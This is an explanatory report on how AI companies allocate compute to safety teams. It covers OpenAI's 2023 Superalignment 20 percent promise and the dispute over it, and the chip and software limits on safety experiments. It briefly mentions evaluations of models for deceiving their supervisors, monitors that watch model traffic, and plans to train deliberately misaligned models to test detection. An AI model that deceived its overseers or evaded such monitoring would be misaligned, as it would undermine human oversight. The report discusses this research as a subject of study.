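# Compute for AI safety teams: how much they get, on which chips, and how outsiders can check

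## The three uses that compete for an AI company's chips

An AI company trains its models, runs them for customers and studies them on one large and expensive stock of processors. Safety researchers, who work to make the models less likely to cause harm, share this stock, and the processors they get determine which experiments they can run. People in the field call computing capacity for training and running AI models "compute". It is the largest operating expense at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that it cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing.

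### Chips, clusters and chip-hours

A chip here means a processor built for AI work. It does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is nearly all the computation an AI model requires. The leading companies mostly use Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Each of the three designers releases new designs every year or two, and the chips of one design form a chip generation.

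An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights. During training, chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far its output is from what it should have been, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat with the next batch. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, which doesn't change the weights. Both require the weights to be in chip memory. A leading model's weights are too large for one chip, so engineers split them across several, which then need a fast network to exchange intermediate results at every step. A group of chips that share such a network and can work on one job is called a cluster, so a company with chips in two distant buildings usually has two clusters.

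AI companies run inference to serve customers, but their researchers also run a great deal of it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute. Their category of internal inference includes tests of new models, coding agents that staff use, and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

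One chip working for one hour gives one chip-hour (or GPU-hour, in documents about GPUs). A team that holds 1,000 chips for a day has 24,000 of them. This measures what the team held, and says little about what it got done. For the latter, engineers count arithmetic operations:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same relation to estimate what training runs cost, and assume a utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 percent for the earlier stages of training. They add that experiments tend to have lower utilisation than big final training runs, because chips stand idle between runs, jobs fail and people have to debug them. Safety research consists largely of experiments, so a safety team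 probably gets less arithmetic out of a chip-hour than a team training a flagship model. An hour on an old chip also yields less arithmetic than an hour on a new one, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance on a stated measure.

### Customers, capability research and safety research

Serving customers means running inference for pay. When someone asks a chatbot a question or gives a coding agent a task, chips in a data centre hold the model's weights and compute the answer. OpenAI serves around a billion people this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts that service and the company's research as two uses of the same computing power.

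Capability research is work meant to make models more capable. Its best-known part is the training run that produces a released model, but Denain and Wu found that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent most of their research money on experiments at various scales, model-generated training data, basic research, and models they never released. This spending has no natural ceiling, because a company that has finished its training run still has other ideas to try, and each of them can use chips.

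Safety research is work meant to make models less likely to cause harm. It overlaps with capability research, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is both safer and easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. A company that wants to report a large safety budget has an incentive to count such work as safety research.

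Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, puts the competition between these uses into one equation. Let x, s and i be the shares of a company's compute that go to capability research, safety research and inference for customers. Then

x + s + i = 1, with x, s, i ≥ 0

and an extra point for s has to come out of x or i. If it comes out of i, customers get less service. If it comes out of x, the next models arrive later. Gan's is a theoretical model, but Anthropic describes its own compute in much the same terms: in its prospectus, which Gan quotes, the company calls it "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use.

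A manager who moves a cluster from customers to the safety team gives up considerable revenue. According to Forlini, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the quarter when it spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars for every dollar of compute. That spending presumably includes chips that did research and earned nothing that quarter. If so, the chips that served customers earned more than that average.

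The competition between these uses mattered more because, for most of 2026, it was hard for a company short of chips to get more quickly. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for model output was growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent that year, according to Epoch AI. New capacity also takes time to arrive. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom in April, it expected the first of the new chips to come online in 2027. So a company's total supply of chips is more or less fixed within any given month.

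The shortage has eased somewhat since. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in the market for Nvidia's chips. Parekh (2026) collects the figures in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. At the end of November, rents for several Nvidia generations were 9 to 24 percent below their autumn peaks, and Anthropic was reportedly not going to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips. But the competition has not ended. Rents for the B200, one of the newer generations, were still 48 percent higher than in late August, and even when a chip-hour costs less, somebody else in the company could use it. The H200 lease suggests that slack appears first among older chips, so a safety team that relies on what other teams can spare will probably get many older chips.

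A company may not be able to move all of its chips freely between these uses. Some of the chips that serve its models belong to partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell access to those models on their own clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move such chips to research. Other chips are idle for reasons that reallocation would not change. Dean and Larsen list downtime, spares kept in case of failure, and new racks that have not started work. Anthropic warns investors, in a passage Gan cites, that if its needs change, it may be left with leased hardware that suits them poorly.

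### What safety researchers do with a chip

"Safety research" covers several kinds of work, and they load the hardware in different ways.

Interpretability researchers run a model and record the intermediate numbers it computes between the question and the answer, to find out how it arrives at its output. Alignment training changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, and it uses chips in the same way as any other training. In oversight experiments, researchers use models to check the work of other models, often a weaker one to check a stronger one, and may need chips for both at once. Evaluations test a model for dangerous behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or deceiving its supervisors. They often take a lot of inference, because testers repeat each task many times. In monitoring, a second model, typically a smaller one, reads the traffic between customers and the main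 model and flags misuse.

The need for monitoring grows with sales, unlike the need for either kind of research. A company whose traffic doubles will need roughly twice the monitoring, even if it starts no new research. Dean and Larsen count misuse monitors separately from both kinds of research, though others might reasonably count them as safety work. A reader comparing two companies' safety shares therefore has to know whether each company's published figure includes monitoring.

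### How much, on which chips, and with what right to keep them

Anyone judging an allocation of compute to safety needs to know how much compute the safety team gets, which chips it gets, and what right it has to keep them.

The amount is usually given as a safety share, the fraction of a total that goes to safety work. The total should be stated, but people often leave it out. In Gan's scenario a company's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share of it doubles too. A share of the compute the company had on a fixed date stays the same size as the company's total grows. OpenAI made a promise of this fixed kind in 2023, when it committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. The promise later led to a dispute over what the company delivered.

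The choice of chips matters because a job that runs well in one place may run badly or not at all in another. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, had trouble connecting its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites because of network delays and mismatched chips. It then rented the facility to Anthropic, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The same chips that were a poor fit for SpaceX's planned use were worth a great deal of rent to a company with other plans. Jobs also don't move freely between makes of chip. Anthropic has software that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and Forlini quotes the company as saying that this took "years of significant investment to build".

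Chip-hours alone don't measure usable compute. Compute is usable if the planned experiment can run on it, with the model the experiment concerns, in the time available. A cluster of old chips may be enough to study a small model but not the company's newest one.

A safety team's right to keep its chips depends on who can take them away, and when. Inside a company, this usually happens through preemption, in which a higher-priority job interrupts a running job and takes its chips. If customers have priority, the safety team's experiments stop whenever traffic rises. The company may also lose chips itself, because it rents most of them. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX commit it to paying $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either party can end them on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also tells its investors that Amazon, Google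 and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". A company that could lose chips on 90 days' notice cannot firmly promise them to its safety team for a year.

The amount of compute assigned to a safety team can greatly overstate how much the team can use for the work it needs to do. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and assigns 10,000 of them to its safety team for four weeks. The company announces that safety received 10 percent of its chip-hours for the period, or 6.72 million out of 67.2 million. The team wants to examine the newest model's internal activity before the model is released at the end of the four weeks. But 8,000 of the team's chips are of an older generation, in a cluster where the new model does not run. The other 2,000 are suitable, but customers have priority on them and use them for twelve hours a day. That leaves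 the team 2,000 × 12 × 28 = 672,000 chip-hours, or 1 percent of the company's total.

If each run of the experiment needs twenty uninterrupted hours, and the team can't save a half-finished run and resume it, no run finishes and the usable compute for this experiment is zero, even though the announced 10 percent is still accurate. The team could use the 8,000 older chips on smaller models and might learn something from them, but it would have nothing to report about the model the company is about to release.

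## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent and the dispute over what was delivered

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the compute it then had for work on a single safety problem. Ten months later it disbanded the team it had formed for that work, and people who had been on or near the team said it never received anything close to a fifth. This is the best-documented dispute over safety compute, but OpenAI has never published the figures that would settle it, and the two sides disagree about what was promised.

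### The wording of July 2023

Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, made the promise when they announced a new team, Superalignment, which they would lead. Its subject was superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans. At the time, developers taught models to behave well by having people judge their answers. Leike and Sutskever expected this to fail once people could no longer judge the answers, and they gave themselves four years to find a better method.

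The promise appears twice in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in different words. In the opening paragraph, Leike and Sutskever introduce the team and add that OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, they promise the same share "over the next four years" to solve superintelligence alignment. They call the new team their "chief basic research bet" there, but also say they expect "many teams to contribute". On its own, the first passage suggests that the compute was for the team, but the second is closer to a budget that several teams might share to work on the problem.

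They also said the new team's research would come "in addition to existing work" at OpenAI on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias.

The research plan required a lot of compute, probably more in the later years than the early ones. Leike and Sutskever wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, a model about as good as a human at alignment research, and then run it at great scale. First they had to develop a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Then they had to check the resulting model with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal computations. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. A sensible four-year budget could start small and grow, but it could not start near zero, because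 the early steps also involve training and running models.

Leike posted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). His post and much of the coverage left out the words "secured to date". The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20 percent of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include chips the company had yet to buy. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". So within weeks, many people believed OpenAI had made a bigger promise than the one it published, and had made it to a single team.

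### Refused requests and resignations

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team never got a separate allocation. It drew on OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not comment.

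The team still published some research. In December 2023 it reported experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

His sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five of them said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If that source is right, the boardroom fight didn't cause the shortage, though it may have made it worse.

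Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that the research was getting harder. Leike wrote this under his own name, within months of the events, and he was in a position to know. But he gave no figure, and he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20 percent promise or complain about the quality of the chips. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

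Kahn's article appeared four days after the resignation. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They asked him not to name them because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity. The fear was reasonable, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to claw back the equity of former employees who criticised it. But because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell which of them had seen the budget and which had heard about it from colleagues.

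One of them also told Kahn that OpenAI had never set a clear method for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly. They thanked him and described an approach to safety that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing. Such testing is safety work by most definitions, but OpenAI had promised the 20 percent for a different problem.

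### OpenAI's account of the promise

That July, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. They asked what steps it was taking to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research or, if it would not honour the commitment, for the actual percentage. The senators, too, left out the qualifier "secured to date".

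Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He wrote that the company had always meant the commitment for safety efforts across OpenAI rather than for one particular team. Altman repeated this in a 1 August post that NDTV reproduced, committing OpenAI to "at least 20% of the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither man said how much compute safety work had received so far.

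OpenAI's announcement said that many teams would contribute, so a shortage on the Superalignment team doesn't by itself prove that the company broke its promise. OpenAI's reply is weaker on what the compute was for. In 2023 the company promised it for superintelligence alignment and listed the safety of current models as separate, existing work. Kwon and Altman spoke of safety in general, which would let OpenAI count that existing work towards the 20 percent.

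A company that is allowed to count monitoring as safety compute can get most of the way to a 20 percent share without giving its alignment researchers any chips. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute use, as reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 chip-hours, or about 17 percent of the total, though it presumably applies to less than everything.

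In September 2024, the month after Altman's post, Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, testified in the Senate that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had left "after struggling to get the resources they needed". This contradicted the company's reassurances. Unlike Kahn's sources, Saunders made his claim to legislators under his own name. However, "resources" can mean staff as well as chips, and he gave no amount.

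### The New Yorker's figures

The first published estimate of the team's compute came in April 2026, almost two years after the team ended, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of Altman. *OpenAI #16*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the passages on compute. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it had between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money.

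Farrow and Marantz note, directly after the sentence about better hardware, that OpenAI disputes this. The denial certainly applies to the researchers' belief about why they had poor chips. It is less clear whether OpenAI also disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure, or that the team's compute was mostly on the oldest cluster. OpenAI could accept both and still maintain, as Kwon did in 2024, that the promise was for the whole company and for several years.

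Farrow and Marantz also write, in the same passages, that Leike complained to Murati about the shortage and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They don't attribute the story, but it may well come from Leike, whom they interviewed. It fits with Kahn's earlier report that Murati helped decide on the team's requests. If she did say this, it is hard to reconcile with the company's later position. Had she understood the promise as a company-wide budget with years left to run, she could easily have answered that other teams were getting part of the compute and that more would come later.

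Leike also told Farrow and Marantz that the announcement had been "a pretty effective retention tool". They estimate that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. On Leike's account, then, the promise helped OpenAI keep researchers who might have left, before anyone could check whether the chips would arrive.

### How many separate sources there are

The 1 to 2 percent figure has since appeared in many places, which makes it look better supported than it is, because the repetitions all trace back to the New Yorker's reporting. Tech Brew repeated it from the New Yorker. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's consumer protection law, and the *Complaint* (2026) includes both the percentage and the remark about the worst chips. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* then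 reported both as claims from the lawsuit. But the complaint's footnotes for them lead back to the New Yorker, and the attorney general makes the allegations only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

Kahn and the New Yorker investigated separately, but some of the same people may have spoken to both. Together, the two investigations rely on about six to ten unnamed people. They agree on the quantity of compute, and Leike's and Saunders's on-the-record statements are consistent with their accounts. The claim about the oldest cluster has less support because it comes from one unnamed researcher, and Kahn reported nothing like it in 2024. The belief that OpenAI kept the good hardware for paying work is an inference by people who saw which chips they got but may not have known why.

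Several parts of the story don't depend on unnamed sources. OpenAI's own publications establish the wording of its 2023 promise, and its later restatements, the end of the team and Leike's objection about compute are also on the record. The complaint from Florida also quotes an email, again by way of the New Yorker, in which Leike told the board that OpenAI put product and revenue first and AI capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". If the quotation is accurate, he was making the same objection inside the company, though he gave no figure in either case.

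Court proceedings could in principle reveal the allocation records. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, made private journals, text messages and emails public. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the judge accepted the advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. His case was about OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business, so the dismissal did not settle how much compute the team received.

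### One quantity, several verdicts

Suppose everyone agreed on how many chips the team had. They could still disagree about whether OpenAI kept its promise, for three reasons:

- The compute may have been for the Superalignment team, or for safety work anywhere in the company.
- The 20 percent may refer to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, or to everything it had as it grew. The original wording supports only the first, but the senators and Altman himself later used words that fit the second.
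- It may be a rate, with a fifth of the chips set aside throughout the four years, or a sum, with a fifth of one year's compute spread over four years. The sum works out at the "5% a year" that Kahn's source mentioned.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart these readings are. A company has 10,000 identical chips in the first year after its promise, and the number doubles every year, to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. For all four years, its alignment team has 500 chips and its other safety teams have 1,500 between them. The alignment team therefore receives 500 × 4 = 2,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for one year, or 8,760 chip-hours). All safety work, including alignment, receives 2,000 × 4 = 8,000 chip-years, and the company as a whole uses 150,000.

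| What the company promised | Chip-years owed over four years | If only the alignment team counts (2,000 delivered) | If all safety work counts (8,000 delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum: 20% of one year of the original chips | 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 | Kept | Kept |
| A rate: 20% of the original chips in every year | 0.20 × 10,000 × 4 = 8,000 | Broken | Kept |
| 20% of the growing total | 0.20 × 150,000 = 30,000 | Broken | Broken |

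The alignment team's 2,000 chip-years are all of what the company owed under the first reading of its promise, a quarter under the second and a fifteenth under the third. They are also 1.3 percent of all the compute the company used. A spokesperson relying on the first reading could correctly say that the company kept its promise, and an employee could correctly tell a reporter that the team got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute.

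OpenAI would have trouble using this defence for the ten and a half months in which the Superalignment team existed. In the example, the team's share is 5 percent in the first year and falls below 2 percent only in the third, after the company has grown a great deal. OpenAI's compute was growing too, so 1 to 2 percent of its total at the time was a larger fraction of what it had in July 2023. But even if the total doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it averaged only about twice the July 2023 level over those months. The team's 1 to 2 percent would then equal 2 to 4 percent of the original compute, still less than 5. If the four people are right about the figure, and if the compute was for the team, OpenAI was behind even on the least demanding reading that spreads the promised compute evenly.

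OpenAI may have planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the four years. If so, it has not yet broken its promise and can't be shown to have done so until July 2027, four years after the announcement. This is somewhat plausible because Leike and Sutskever's research plan called for the most compute after they had built their automated researcher. But the team that was to build it is gone, and OpenAI has announced no schedule for the rest of the compute. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, which concerns the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One offhand remark is weak evidence, but it is not what one would expect from a company about to put a very large amount of compute into the problem.

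### What OpenAI left unspecified

OpenAI named a percentage, a starting date and a period, but not the total in chips, chip-hours or dollars, so nobody outside the company could work out how much compute 20 percent was. "Secured" could mean the chips OpenAI was running in July 2023, or it could include capacity it had reserved but not yet received, which would make the promise considerably larger. OpenAI set no yearly or quarterly amounts that the team could have used to show that delivery was behind schedule, and it did not commit to reporting its progress. It also did not say whether other teams could interrupt the safety researchers' computing jobs or take their chips back at the next quarterly review.

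The announcement also set no standard for the chips. The researcher who complained about the oldest cluster did not name its hardware, which, given its age, may have been Nvidia's V100 or A100 generation. Putting the team on that cluster broke no published term, whatever chips it had. Tying a promise to the compute a company has on a fixed date even makes old hardware likely, because those chips age while the company buys better ones for other work. If OpenAI had given its safety researchers the oldest fifth of its chips in July 2023 and left them with those chips until July 2027, it could have said it had kept the promise as written, even though the chips would by then have been at least four years old.

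## Which chips can run which safety experiments

A four-year-old chip can still do useful safety research, but a large model may run so slowly on it that the results arrive after the model is released. To find out whether an old cluster is good enough for an experiment, a team has to compare the experiment's needs with the chips' memory, speed and software.

### What published studies used

Several recent interpretability papers list the hardware they used. Most of them involve training a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers that a model computes at one of its layers (the processing steps that a text passes through in order). The autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features from a long list it has learned. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can name. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to imitate what part of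 a layer does to the numbers.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) is largely about Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). The items in its compute budget add up to roughly 900 to 1,000 hours on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A server with eight H200s could do that in about five days. A typical training run took only about three hours on one chip, but the researchers repeated runs with many different settings. They could have spread most of this work over chips with no network between them.

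Other teams used older hardware. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) used rented A40, A100 and H100 chips, for an estimated total of 500 A100-hours plus 100 for preliminary experiments. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares saved copies of a model from different stages of training to track how its features emerge. Each comparison of two copies took about six hours on a single A100. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one autoencoder for a language model took about 24 hours on an A100 with only 40 GB of memory, and the toy models took half an hour on a consumer graphics card.

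The compute required rises quickly when researchers want to cover a whole model. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used 32 H200s to train a transcoder for every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Gemma Scope, a large public set of autoencoders, took about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and Google trained that model on 8 trillion tokens, so 15 percent is roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations. At 30 percent utilisation, this would take an H100 about 60,000 hours, about sixty times the budget of the 2026 study.

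Some tools are also too large for a single chip. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built tools that follow features across several layers at once. The number of parameters in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers, so doubling the layers quadruples the memory. They had to split the tools across many chips. Even with Google's hardware, they trained the most demanding type, which spans every layer, only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

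None of these studies trained a model to behave differently or had one model supervise another. A team planning such work can estimate the hardware it needs from the sizes of the models. Full training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for the gradient used to update it, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the two running averages kept by the usual training method. An alignment-training experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB, which fits on two 80 GB A100s. Running the same model takes 16 GB, which fits on one 32 GB V100.

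An oversight experiment, in which one model checks another's work, needs memory for both. If the overseer has 8 billion parameters and the other model has 70 billion, their weights take 156 GB at 16 bits per parameter. But the two models exchange only text, which takes up little space, so the overseer can run on old chips and the larger model on newer ones. This is less convenient if researchers want to train both together.

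### Five generations of Nvidia chips

The table covers five generations of Nvidia chips, from the V100 to Rubin, the newest, which Nvidia says is in full production. The V100 figures come from its datasheet (Nvidia, 2019), and the others come from Nvidia's pages for the A100, H100, GB200 and Rubin. Speeds are peaks, in trillions of operations per second.

| Per chip | V100 | A100 | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
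|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 186 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.9 TB/s | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| 16-bit speed | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | not listed | 624 (integers only) | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit floating-point speed | none | none | none | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Speed of the link to other chips | 0.3 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
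| Chips per fast-linked group | 8, or 16 in one server design | 4, 8 or 16 | 4 or 8 | 72 | 72 |

Some of the source pages give higher numbers than the table. Nvidia often advertises the speed a chip reaches when half of a model's weights are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most safety experiments can't count on this, so the table gives speeds without it. "GB200" strictly refers to a module with two GPUs, but the table gives figures for one GPU, which match those listed by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. For Rubin, a preliminary Nvidia datasheet from June 2026 listed a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but the product page now lists 19.2 TB/s.

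If a model's weights don't fit in the memory of the available chips, the experiment can't run in the ordinary way, however long the team is willing to wait. The team can keep part of the model in the server's main memory and copy it to the chips piece by piece, but this is usually too slow for anything beyond a few short tests.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, limits how fast a model can generate text. For each token, the chip has to read all the weights the model uses to produce it. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits has 16 GB of weights. A V100 reads 900 GB per second, so it can generate at most 900 ÷ 16 ≈ 56 tokens per second in one conversation, and an H100 about 209. The chip can serve many conversations each time it reads the weights, which is why companies group their customers' requests. Evaluators can group their tests too, unless each test depends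 on the result of the last.

Arithmetic speed matters most in training and in reading long texts, where the chip uses each weight many times after fetching it. From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic speed rose 32-fold and memory bandwidth 21-fold, but memory capacity rose only ninefold. An old chip is therefore at a smaller disadvantage in work that mainly needs memory capacity than in training. Because the gap between two chips depends on the task, it is hard to count a fleet in H100-equivalents.

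Nine scientific programs ran 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast on an A100 as on a V100, according to slides from ALCF (2021), a US government supercomputing centre. The gain was closer to the increase in memory bandwidth (1.7 times, for the 40 GB A100) than to the increase in 16-bit arithmetic speed (2.5 times). The programs simulate things such as molecules and fluids, so they are an imperfect guide to AI work.

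A chip's number formats can also make an experiment harder to run. The same slides list FP16 as the only format that the V100's fast matrix units accept, while the A100 also takes BF16, another 16-bit format. BF16 covers a much wider range of values with less precision, and developers now use it for most large models. FP16 can't hold a number above 65,504. If a model computes a larger intermediate value, a V100 running it in FP16 will produce an error or nonsense. Interpretability researchers study these intermediate values, so they would eventually notice the problem, but they would need a workaround before they could start the study.

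The newest chips improve most on older ones at 4-bit and 8-bit precision. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. Companies serve customers at the lower precisions wherever quality allows, while much research still runs at 16 bits. A company therefore loses less speed by moving its 16-bit experiments from Rubin to GB200 chips than by moving its customer traffic.

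The size of the fast-linked group determines how many chips can work on one layer of a model at the same time, because data leaving the group has to travel over a slower network. A group of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and a rack of 72 GB200s has 13.4 TB. Most of the difference comes from the size of the group, since a single GB200 has little more than twice the memory of an H100.

### Which software still supports old chips

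An old chip, such as Nvidia's V100, may have enough memory and still be unable to run current code. AI software for Nvidia chips depends on CUDA, the company's programming platform, and Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that developers can't compile programs for the V100 with CUDA 13.0 or later. Programs built with version 12.9 or earlier will keep running, and Nvidia will maintain a driver for the chip until mid-2028.

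Most researchers use CUDA through PyTorch, a free library in which developers write most AI research code. PyTorch's maintainers removed support for the V100, whose design is called Volta, from one of their standard builds because an Nvidia library that PyTorch depends on had dropped it, according to *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*. That left an older build based on CUDA 12.6. PyTorch's *Notice* says version 2.14 is the last to include that build, and daily test versions of it stopped on 7 September 2026. Nvidia had already dropped the V100 from its ready-made PyTorch packages at release 25.01, according to its *PyTorch Release 25.02*.

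A team with V100s can stay on PyTorch 2.14 or compile later versions itself, and the maintainers still check that compiling them for the V100 works. Either choice takes staff time, and will take more as new models come with code that expects newer versions. Someone who receives 1,000 V100s in December 2026 should therefore ask who will maintain the software. The A100 doesn't have this problem yet, because PyTorch's CUDA 13 builds include it.

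A chip also loses support for the fastest code before it loses support altogether. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and it takes a large share of the computing time for long texts. Specialists write programs for it, called kernels, to suit particular chips. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, recommends version 2 of the widely used FlashAttention kernel for the A100's generation and version 3 for the H100's. Dao-AILab's *FlashAttention-4 (CuTeDSL)* is for the H100's and GB200's generations, so it leaves out the A100 and V100.

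PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that custom versions of attention ran 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast with the new kernel as with the previous method when arithmetic was the limit. Interpretability researchers, who sometimes alter the attention step to see what a model does without it, would benefit. On an A100, they can run the same experiment with the older method, but it takes longer.

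### A model with a trillion parameters

The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but a trillion parameters is a realistic figure for a large one. Nvidia uses an open model of that size, Kimi K2.5, in its own performance comparisons. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the weights take 2 TB. Dividing this by the memory of one chip, and rounding up, gives the smallest number of chips that can hold them:

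| Use of the model | Memory | V100 (32 GB) | A100 or H100 (80 GB) | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running it at 16 bits | 2 TB | 63 | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| Running it at 8 bits | 1 TB | 32 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Running it at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 16 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Full training, 16 bytes per parameter | 16 TB | 500 | 200 | 87 | 56 |

In practice, a team would need more than these minimums, partly because chips come in groups. The 63 V100s would take eight servers of eight chips each, and the 13 H100s would take two such servers. Six GB200s are a small part of one rack. Full training of the model doesn't fit in the memory of a GB200 rack, but it would fit in a GB300 rack (20 TB, according to Nvidia) or a Rubin rack (20.7 TB).

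The counts also allow memory only for the weights, gradients and training averages. A model also stores intermediate results for every token it has processed so far, and these can take up much of the memory when texts are long or many tests run in parallel. Training requires storing more of these results than running the model does.

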